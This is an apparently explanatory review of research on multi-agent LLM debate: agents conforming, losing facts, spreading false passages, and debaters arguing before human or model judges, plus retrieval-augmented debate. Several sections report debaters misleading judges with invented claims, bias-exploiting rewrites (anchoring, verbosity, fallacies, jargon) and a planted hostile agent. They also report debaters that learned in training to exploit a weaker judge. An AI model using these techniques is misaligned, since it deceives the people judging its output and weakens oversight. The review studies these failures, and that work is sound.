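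Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If agents write their messages using only the material they are given, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than that material does. A reader who makes perfect use of the full material therefore doesn't need the messages.

Models read text imperfectly, so the theorem doesn't rule out debate reducing misreading. Tran and Kiela tested this case by corrupting the supplied text. When they replaced 70% of it with random tokens, a system that split the work into steps overtook the single agent. They did not run this test with debate, and a contract with an unusual exception is difficult in a different way from scrambled text.

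Comparisons that give copies of a model equal effort with and without an exchange have produced conflicting results:

- Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that debate beat an equally expensive vote by about one percentage point with two models. The gain with a third was smaller and could be due to chance. The agents' errors also became more alike as the debate went on.
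- In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their answers alone did at least as well as debaters on hard exam questions, with all three models.
- Li and colleagues found the opposite in a follow-up with reasoning models, where private revision ended with fewer right answers than debate.
- Zhao and colleagues found that debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% and a vote among 20 answers 71.6%. But 2.5 of those 3.2 points come from a single set of 60 questions about morality.

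All of these studies measured whether final answers were right, so they don't show whether debate at equal cost removes more fabrications than misreadings.

### Which errors should persist?

If the probability argument is right, debate will remove errors that differ between agents and leave those they share. Errors of the same type can fall into either group. If a model invents a case name or an odd figure, another copy will probably invent a different one, and the disagreement exposes both. But if several copies invent a $5 million liability cap because such caps are common, the fabrication should survive.

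The same applies to misinterpretation and omission. If every copy tends to read a clause as its ordinary version and so misses an exception, that error should survive the debate, but one copy's chance misreading of a date should not. An omission should survive if no copy checks for that kind of clause.

Shared priors therefore don't by themselves explain why fabrication fell in the contract experiment and misinterpretation did not. They would explain it only if debaters share misreadings more often than inventions, which nobody has measured. Debate in that experiment reduced invented numeric clauses much less than invented obligations, as we would expect if copies tend to invent the same typical amounts. But the two kinds of invention may also have started at different rates.

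The link to training is also an inference. Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main test. The rest could come from shared training data, but also from similar architectures or from wording that confuses models but not people. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sorted 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing each other's wrong assumptions. That count doesn't distinguish assumptions the agents began with from ones they picked up during the debate.

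None of these studies varied only the debaters' training. The nearest experiments changed the prompt. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes debates in which one, two or all three agents received the same false passage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers gave the judges, rather than the debaters, a true or false belief to start from.

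A direct test would be to train one of three copies of a model further on contracts in which a particular exception is common. All three would then debate contracts containing that exception and contracts containing exceptions none of them had learned to expect. If the group misread fewer clauses with the familiar exception than it would have without the extra training, but just as many with the unfamiliar ones, shared priors would be the likely cause of the errors that survive debate.

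## What new errors does the exchange itself create?

Shared priors would account for mistakes that agents bring into a debate, but the exchange can also add new ones. An agent may give up a correct answer, a fact may drop out of the discussion, or a false statement may spread from one agent to the others.

Each of these causes of failure can lead to several types of error in the output. Suppose one of three agents reviewing the supply contract notices the exception to the indemnity, but the other two persuade it to accept a summary that omits the exception. The result is a misinterpretation. If the agent also abandons its correct finding that the contract has no liability cap, and the summary reports one, the cap is a fabrication.

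### Giving up a right answer

Batra and colleagues compared debate with a control they call reflection, using 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. In the debates, three copies of one model saw each other's answers and revised their own for three rounds. In reflection, each copy revised for the same number of rounds but saw only its own previous answer.

The researchers then examined responses where an agent changed its answer. They removed all the reasoning the agent had written in that round and made it choose an answer straight after reading the messages it had received. If this choice matched the agent's changed answer, the change was probably settled before the agent wrote any reasoning.

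| Model | Changes settled before any reasoning, debate | Same, reflection | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | +3.6 points |

Neutral filler text in place of Qwen's reasoning barely changed its results, so the gap does not depend on how much text comes before the answer.

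An agent's written argument is therefore often a poor record of why it changed its mind. The agents may still have considered each other's arguments, because a model can weigh an argument while reading it. The other agents' reasoning shifted Qwen's preference about twice as much as their bare answers did. But all three models also responded to labels, giving the same text more weight when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer instead of another agent's. They also gave less weight to a professor with a poor track record than to an agent with no description.

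Unanimous wrong answers became more common, but overall accuracy did not fall. If two of three agents start out wrong, the majority is already wrong, and persuading the third only makes the group look more certain. This seems to be mostly what happened, since groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The main harm was the loss of disagreement as a warning sign, as in the medical panels that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

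Longer debates removed almost all disagreement. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. By the effective-votes formula, three debating agents were then equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, and three reflecting agents to 1.70 to 2.10. These are small models, and larger ones might change their answers less often.

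Debate can also make the final answer worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all now outdated. They compared the majority answer before debate with the one after two rounds.

| Test | Groups that got worse | Groups that improved | Largest fall | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
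| Common sense | 10 | 0 | 8.0 points | none |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 7 | 3 | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Grade-school mathematics | 4 | 6 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

Many of these changes are small, and each test used samples of only 100 questions. Debate may have done the least harm in mathematics because an agent can check a worked solution step by step but has little to check in a common-sense question.

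Debate lowered accuracy most in groups of weaker models. Two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost about eight points on both common sense and general knowledge, while two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent lost at most 2.2 points on any test. Three Mistral agents fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, no better than guessing among the test's four options. Conformity alone is unlikely to explain that drop, and the scoring program may have failed to read some answers. Batra and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing accuracy only on questions where every agent gave a readable answer.

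Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents and found that more of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way round. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce these switches, and in many cases increased them.

### Losing facts

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, traced individual facts through discussions of 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. Each dispute came with the question of whether the poster was in the wrong, and each news story with a yes/no question about a public issue. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short, separate facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understood or judged the case.

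Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position of yes or no. The agents then discussed the case for three rounds, and after each round a scoring model recorded which facts their latest messages contained. The table gives the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned, in discussions where every agent read all the others' messages.

| Model | Moral disputes, round 1 | Moral disputes, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
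|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 46.5% | 65.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 92.9% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 92.4% | 71.5% |

Before the discussion, the agents' messages together contained nearly all of the critical facts. GPT-4.1 did worst when agents could pass messages only along a tree or a chain, losing about 72% of the critical facts in the news stories.

A model also drops details when it rewrites its own answer without any exchange. Copies of GPT-4.1 that worked alone for three rounds lost 19.2% of the critical facts in the news stories, while copies in a full discussion lost 67.8%, so most of the loss in this case came from the exchange.

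The missing facts are omissions, and a test that scores only the final yes or no would not detect them. In the supply contract, one agent might mention the non-compete clause in the first round. By the third round, all three might agree that the contract is "fairly restrictive" without mentioning the clause. Wan and colleagues found this kind of drift towards generalities, with the surviving facts averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale of abstraction and the lost facts 2.33.

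These figures describe the agents' latest messages, so a reader of the whole transcript could still find the facts in earlier rounds. The loss matters most when a system builds its answer from the last round alone. Which facts are critical is also debatable, since human annotators agreed only moderately when they checked GPT-5's labels.

Wan and colleagues also report that individual agents lost between 60.5% and 84.8% of their own critical facts, but these figures probably overstate the loss. They are based on the overlap between the facts an agent started with and the facts in its latest message, calculated with the same measure that Hendrycks and colleagues used for contract clauses. If an agent starts with four facts and its latest message contains those four plus four it learned from the others, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.5 even though the agent has lost nothing. The figures for the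 whole group don't have this problem, because the group starts with all the facts and has none left to learn.

The facts that remained in the discussion often gave a distorted picture. GPT-5 judged that those left after round one would mislead a reader in 31.0% of the moral disputes and 33.9% of the news stories. After round three, the figures were 64.5% and 58.4%.

It is less clear how often lost facts lead to a wrong verdict. In a separate test on uncontroversial disputes, the group gave the wrong verdict in 19.2% of cases that a single model with all the facts had judged correctly. The test included only cases the single model got right, so the group could not have done better, and some of its errors may be ordinary variation between runs.

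Simple changes to the agents did little to preserve facts. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but hardly affected how many facts survived. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, while a group of three GPT versions kept only 35.7%. Most of this difference probably comes from including better models, because the three models in the mixed group averaged about 56% when each worked only with copies of itself. Wan and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that mixing models slows the loss.

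### Spreading a false statement

An agent can also bring a false statement into the debate from something it has read. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* reports an experiment with three open models in which no agent tried to deceive the others. Some agents received a short passage that supported a wrong answer, presented as extra information. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task, while irrelevant text usually lowered it by at most six.

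The researchers compared debate with a vote among three agents that never communicated. They gave the false passage to the same number of agents in both setups. Without this control, debate would look resistant to misinformation whenever two well-informed agents simply outnumbered the third.

When one agent in three had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. Unlike a vote, a debate lets a misinformed agent persuade the others.

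When two or all three agents had read the misleading passage, debate usually scored higher than voting, by up to 24 points. An informed agent can correct a misinformed majority in a debate but not in a vote. That can't explain the gain when all three were misinformed, so reading each other's answers may also have made agents question the passage. Even with that gain, the group scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had never read the passage.

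The misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed with 50% to 93% of the other agents, compared with 7% to 39% for well-informed agents. They weren't unusually persuasive, since a well-informed agent that disagreed with one adopted its answer no more often than any other dissenter's. The others adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

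The debates used only false passages that two scoring models had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary false documents would probably do less harm. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had the false passage. The warning did no measurable harm when the passage was true.

Wan and colleagues tested a more hostile case, in which they gave one agent a false version of a news story and told it to argue the opposite side. The false content reached 58.9% of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1, the model behind every agent, could identify all of the false stories when it had the full article. The share of critical facts that survived fell to 19.3%. The paper compares this with 46.5% without the hostile agent, but 46.5% matches its figure for moral disputes. The figure for news stories was 32.2%, so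 the hostile agent probably reduced fact survival by about half as much as the paper suggests.

Passing text between agents doesn't always spread errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) studied chains of two or three agents that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version without debating the other agents. Over 250 three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

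A text can have a lower hallucination score and yet be less accurate. The score depends partly on how closely each claim resembles a reference fact, measured with embeddings, and partly on whether a scoring model rates the claim as supported. It is not a percentage of false claims, since even a claim that matched a reference exactly would score above zero. If later agents replaced unusual details with textbook generalities, the score would fall even where the details were true. This would fit the loss of specifics that Wan and colleagues found, but a two-point drop in accuracy is too small to show much by itself.

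The two results may also differ because the false statements came from different sources. In the misinformation experiment, the agent had a document that supported its claim. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues ran, the claim came only from an earlier agent, so a later agent had less reason to keep it.

### How common are these failures?

*M3MAD-Bench*, one of two studies that examined why debates failed, attributes 65 of 100 failures to agents reinforcing each other's assumptions. In another 17, the right answer appeared during the debate but the final selection step missed it. The exchange didn't necessarily cause these failures, because a majority vote without any discussion can also discard a right answer. The other 18 include debates in which agents with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus and debates that deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems, so giving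 in was the main cause of fewer than one failure in five.

*Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results for programming tasks. Three agents debated tasks such as translating code between Java and Python, and a judge chose the best answer at each stage. The paper examines 786 debates in which the judge found no acceptable answer. In 59% of these, most agents agreed at the start but disagreed by the end. In 28% they disagreed throughout, and in only 13% did they move from disagreement to agreement.

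The researchers also assigned each failure a main cause. The table adds up their counts across the three patterns.

| Main cause | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's earlier choice steered the agents towards a wrong answer | 172 | 22% |
| Agents with the same answer found different faults in it and drifted apart | 159 | 20% |
| Agents agreed on the general answer but not on the details | 128 | 16% |
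| Agents responded to each other and lost track of the original code | 110 | 14% |
| Agents kept repeating their first answers | 77 | 10% |
| Agents held different false assumptions | 65 | 8% |
| Agents shared a false assumption | 50 | 6% |
| Agents gave in to the majority | 25 | 3% |

Shared assumptions and majority pressure account for only 9% of these failures, but the definition of failure excludes most of the cases where these causes would matter. If the agents agree on a wrong answer and the judge accepts it, the debate doesn't count as a failure. This was common, for example, in a task where the agents had to work out which input would make a program produce a given output. The judge rejected every answer on only 12.5% of the task's problems, but the system's answers were wrong 44% of the time with GPT-4o and 68% with DeepSeek-Coder.

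Neither study recorded whether the final errors were fabrications, misinterpretations or omissions, and the contract experiment's published figures don't break down the new mistakes by type. So none of this work shows which types of error the exchange adds most often.

There is better evidence that long debates can damage good answers. Chun and colleagues stopped each debate as soon as the judge found an acceptable answer. For code translation, stopping early beat the full-length debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-Coder on one set of Python programs, the share of translations that worked rose from 26% to 62%. Some of the improvement may come from the judge checking answers more often, but much of it probably comes from preventing agents from revising code that already worked.

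## What happens when debaters argue before a separate judge?

In most of the debates described so far, the agents could change their answers, and many new errors arose because they deferred to each other. In the judged debates below, which follow the proposal by Irving and colleagues, each debater defends a fixed answer, right or wrong. The errors that matter are those of the judge, who usually knows less than the debaters.

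### Judging a story without reading it

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens and had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of the now outdated GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge read the arguments but not the story.

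For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, a copy of the same model. It argued for the wrong answer half the time and took questions between rounds. The adviser could write twice as much per round as each debater, so both kinds of transcript had the same maximum length.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |
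| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. The researchers had debaters write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one a model rated most convincing. This helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. When the researchers did the same with a single adviser, the judges became less accurate.

These gains depended on the judge not having the story. In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten general tests, with no text hidden from the judge. Debate scored lower than GPT-4 alone on nine of them, although GPT-4's score alone came from the best of four ways of prompting it. A model reviewing a contract can usually read the contract, so contract review is closer to these trials than to the story test.

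### What a quote checker can catch

A debater whose judge can't see the story could invent lines from it. To prevent this, a program compared every marked quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labelled exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

Model judges at first ignored labels showing whether a debater's quotations had been verified. In a test on 150 questions, their accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. The judges began to discount unverified quotations only after the researchers wrote more explicit instructions.

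The checker confirms that the words are in the text, but not that they mean what the debater claims. In the supply contract, a debater could quote the indemnity and stop just before "except as provided in Section 4.2", and the quotation would pass. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best when they saw only quotations, worse when they saw both quotations and arguments, and worst when they saw only arguments. Letting debaters explain the evidence evidently made it easier for the wrong side to mislead the judge.

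One of their sample debates shows how an opponent can help. The question was about a girl, Teena, who goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. The debater with the wrong answer claimed that Eddie taught her about isotopes on the hike, and quoted his explanation. The other debater replied that this conversation took place at dinner, well after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain.

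The main argument for judged debate is that an opponent who knows the story has a reason to point out that a real passage comes from the wrong scene, which a program that matches words would not detect. The main argument against it is that the judge must still recognise which reading is correct. That was easy in the case of Teena's hike, but it would be harder if both debaters quoted the same clause and disagreed about its scope.

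### Why the judges went wrong

The human judges in the main test made 953 judgments, and 161 were wrong. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the relevant parts of the stories to work out why. The table shows the share of wrong judgments that each cause contributed to. Some wrong judgments had more than one cause.

| Cause | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of an adviser with the wrong answer | 74% | n/a |
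| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| The side with the right answer didn't properly address its opponent's arguments | n/a | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence in it | 11% | 25% |
| The story only implied the right answer | 4% | 14% |
| The exchange was hard to follow | 1% | 9% |
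| The judge relied on a wrong intuition | 3% | 5% |

The most common problem, both with a single adviser and in debate, was omitted evidence. An adviser with the wrong answer could quote accurately and still leave out the passage that disproved its case. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that passage. But in two thirds of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the question.

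Debate did not reduce the judges' own misreadings. The percentages correspond to about 57 wrong verdicts in debates and 104 with a single adviser, from roughly equal numbers of sessions. Misreading or missed evidence therefore contributed to about 14 errors in debates and 11 with an adviser, and wrong intuition contributed to about three in each. These counts are small, but they suggest that debate roughly halved errors by getting more of the evidence to the judges, and that it did not make them read the evidence more carefully.

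### Judges with opinions of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had views on the topic, unlike those in the story test, who had little reason to prefer either answer in advance. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They decided whether claims about the disease were true or false, before and after either a debate or a conversation with a single adviser. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite.

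| Judges | Debate, before → after | Single adviser, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. The abstract's figure of a 15.2% improvement for the mainstream group is the gap between their final scores after debate and after sessions with an adviser. About half of that gap arose because the adviser made them less accurate. They abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the final scores differed by only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

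The result supports the argument that an opponent helps judges, mostly by protecting them from a misleading adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer in about half of the sessions. The published breakdown implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. At these rates, debate does better than a lone adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

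Someone who already has a reliable adviser might therefore judge less accurately after adding an opponent that must defend the other side. But the judges in this study couldn't know how reliable their adviser was, and they might have weighed its advice differently if they had.

### Debates without invented facts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the argument against judged debate more directly. Language models debated four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent person whom many readers had suspected. The instructions forbade inventing facts or bringing in outside evidence, so the debaters could compete only over which facts to emphasise and how to interpret them. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate, but not the story, and chose a suspect.

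The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in most of the debates, using one of four techniques that exploit known biases:

- **Anchoring:** relying on people's tendency to give too much weight to what they read first.
- **Verbosity:** making the argument longer.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal-sounding language that adds no substance.

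On average, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. Only 30% of the judges who saw a rewritten debate identified which side had used the technique. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the judges who didn't identify it.

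The study probably overstates how easily these techniques would work in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't respond to the rewritten arguments, though it might have exposed the fallacy. The study shows that judges often miss these techniques when nobody points them out, but it doesn't test whether an opponent's response would help judges notice them.

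Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. The second pair may have been harder, so speaking order may not be the reason for the gap.

If the two halves were about the same size, as planned, overall accuracy was around 52%, barely better than guessing between two suspects. Keeping to the facts was evidently not enough to lead judges to the right interpretation. No group judged without a debate, so it is unclear whether these debates helped.

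The researchers told the models to use these techniques, but debaters might also learn them in training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as judge, accuracy on mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that training through debate led to less of this exploitation than a standard method in which a model gives feedback on answers.

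### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports how people and models judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered 100 pairs of statements about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The debaters had no shared text to quote, so the one defending the false statement could make things up freely. One debater had to defend the false claim that the United States only explored supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when it actually banned such flights. The debater argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist, but Concorde entered service in 1976.

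Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 20.7% switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 4.3% switched from right to wrong. Another 80 people heard a single adviser. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. However, the debate group started about ten points lower, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

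The results for models varied widely.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. All the models except Gemma finished with higher scores than the human judges, although the title makes the models sound like worse judges than people. The models already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn from debate and more chances to be misled by it.

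The researchers also tested judges that began with a false belief, which they wrote into the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it for strong reasons, so the models may have resisted changing their answers partly because they were following instructions. A judge with a strong prior may still need more than an opponent's argument to change its verdict.

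#### Argument order

Every model judged each debate twice, with the same arguments in opposite orders. Debate raised Llama's accuracy to 83.3% when the true side came first but lowered it sharply, to 42.4%, when the true side came second. Gemma's accuracy in the same two orders was 67.7% and 27.3%.

Order had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in a version of the test that gave it a starting belief. This test is better evidence than the detective study because only the order changed. Anyone using a small model as a judge should run each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did with their model judges, because if the verdict changes with the order, the arguments have not settled the question.

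#### More than one judge

Combining the verdicts of several human judges gave more accurate answers than relying on one. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on a question and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a separately generated debate, so the vote may also have compensated for debaters that argued badly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a similar vote among groups of three people was right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it.

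Accuracy improved much less when the judges were copies of one model. In one test, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged by weighted vote, some starting with a true belief and some with a false one. Their accuracy rose from 52.5% before the debate to 55.3% after it, which could be due to chance. Making three copies discuss the debate until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges that ran on different models and had different personas, but the experiment didn't separate the effects of the models and the personas.

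## Does retrieving outside evidence help?

Debaters who share a mistake may never expose it by discussion alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents related to the question and adds the best matches to the debaters' prompts. These documents can supply a missing fact or refute a shared misconception.

Retrieval would less obviously reduce misreading. In the contract experiment, the model that misread clauses already had the full contract, so a web search couldn't have supplied any missing text. Searching might even have made misreading more likely, because most published indemnity clauses presumably lack the unusual exception, and reading them would tend to confirm the expectation that caused the error.

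### Searching during a debate

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system in which two copies of one model search for evidence while they argue about a claim. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web.

1. Each agent writes a search query and receives the three best-matching documents.
2. Each explains whether its documents support the claim, refute it or leave it open.
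3. Each reads the other's answer, may rewrite its own query, and answers again using the new results.
4. The debate ends when the agents agree and both answers pass two automatic checks. One measures how much of the answer the documents support, and the other how directly it addresses the claim. If this hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge decides.

Rewriting a query can turn up evidence that earlier queries missed. When agents were checking a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the first queries found only his single-season statistics. A later query for "total career RBIs" found the figure they needed, 1,860.

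Jeong and colleagues also tested other combinations of tools. The table shows their GPT-4o-mini results, averaged over four fact-checking datasets, with 200 claims from each.

| What the two agents can search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% |
| One searches the web, the other nothing | 55.1% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other nothing | 61.1% |
| Both search the web | 62.9% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 63.3% |
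| One searches Wikipedia, the other the web | 71.0% |

Retrieval therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points when agents debated. Roughly 11 points came from giving both agents a search tool, and the other 8 from giving them different tools. Jeong and colleagues attribute the 8 points to the tools' different strengths, since agents with the same tool tend to find overlapping documents. But less overlap also gives the agents more evidence in total. The study didn't test a single agent with both sets of documents, which might have done as well.

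The evidence that debate helped is weaker. A single agent that could search Wikipedia averaged 44.0%, less than the 47.0% GPT-4o-mini scored without search, so it was a poor baseline. A better comparison is MADKE, an earlier system in which agents debate using documents retrieved once at the start. Tool-MAD beat it by 3.0 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 17.5 with Llama-3.3-70B. However, MADKE with Llama scored lower than Llama alone, so the 17.5-point gap may also reflect a weak baseline.

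Letting agents rewrite their queries added at most 2.5 points (five claims out of 200) on any dataset, and nothing on one. The automatic checks added as much as 4.5 points.

Searching the live web also makes the scores harder to interpret. The older answer key listed a claim about the Fort Myers police department as true, but the search found that the police chief had recently died, which refuted it. Searching could also inflate scores, because one dataset takes its claims from fact-checking organisations and the search could find their published verdicts.

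### Separating retrieval from debate

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, made a more useful comparison by testing Llama-3.1-8B with debate alone, retrieval alone, both and neither. The table groups their six datasets, each with 500 questions, by question type.

| Questions | Neither | Debate only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact (three datasets) | 31.1% | 33.2% | 45.5% | 45.4% |
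| Several linked facts (two datasets) | 12.7% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 29.8% |
| Common sense, yes or no (one dataset) | 63.2% | 66.2% | 62.6% | 69.2% |

On questions about a single fact, retrieval helped far more than debate, and adding debate to retrieval gained nothing. On questions that required several linked facts, retrieval and debate each raised the score by about eight points alone, and combining them gave roughly the sum of the two gains. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the "debate only" column uses the peer debate of Du and colleagues and the last column uses a different design.

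That design has two debates. In the first, one agent defends the current search queries, another proposes changes and a judge chooses between them. In the second, one agent answers from the retrieved documents and the other from memory. They exchange answers for up to three rounds, and a judge picks one.

The debate about queries had little effect, as in Tool-MAD. The system ended with an average of only 1.06 to 1.17 queries per question. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the datasets with linked facts, adding only the debate about queries to ordinary retrieval raised accuracy from 14.8% to 16.0%, while adding only the debate about answers raised it to 26.0%.

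Giving the documents to every agent, instead of withholding them from one, lowered accuracy on all six datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fell from 28.8% to 22.0%. Hu and colleagues argue that agents with the same documents accept them too readily. An agent that answers from memory can also help when the search fails. On 176 trivia questions for which the retrieved documents lacked the right answer, the debate about answers raised accuracy from 12.5% to 29.0%.

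Debating the answers can lower accuracy when the search succeeds. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, adding this debate reduced accuracy from 38.2% to 34.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to long discussions that drift away from the question. Another possible reason is that the debaters sometimes chose a wrong answer from memory over a correct one from a document.

In one example from Hu and colleagues, a debate corrected a misread document. Two agents were asked whom Fez marries in the sitcom *That '70s Show*. One agent had retrieved a passage stating that he marries Laurie Forman, but it answered "Nina", a girlfriend named in another passage. The other agent answered "Jackie Burkhart" from memory. While rebutting that answer, the first agent went back to the right passage, and both agents then agreed on Laurie. Neither began with the right answer, so a vote between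 them would have failed. Hu and colleagues don't report how often debate corrected such errors.

### Arguing over the same evidence

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, a claim-checking system that retrieves all its evidence before the debate. Two debaters receive the same evidence, and one must support the claim while the other refutes it. After each round, a moderator summarises the dispute and decides whether to continue. When the debate ends, the moderator rules that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient or is conflicting.

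He and colleagues tested the system on 500 real claims from AVeriTeC, one of the datasets used for Tool-MAD. They varied the evidence, so its effect can be compared with that of the debate. The best evidence was what human fact-checkers had used.

| System | No evidence | Retrieved evidence | Fact-checkers' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 34.4% | 52.2% | 64.2% |
| Two GPT-4o agents cooperating | 40.6% | 57.0% | 75.2% |
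| Debate with GPT-4o as moderator | 41.6% | 57.4% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone, trained for the task | 57.6% | 70.2% | 80.4% |
| Debate with a trained Llama-3.1-8B moderator | 65.0% | 72.0% | 83.4% |

Evidence raised scores more than debate did. With GPT-4o as moderator, retrieved evidence raised the score by about 16 points, and the fact-checkers' evidence raised it by another 18. With retrieved evidence, debate scored five points higher than GPT-4o alone but only 0.4 points higher than two cooperating agents.

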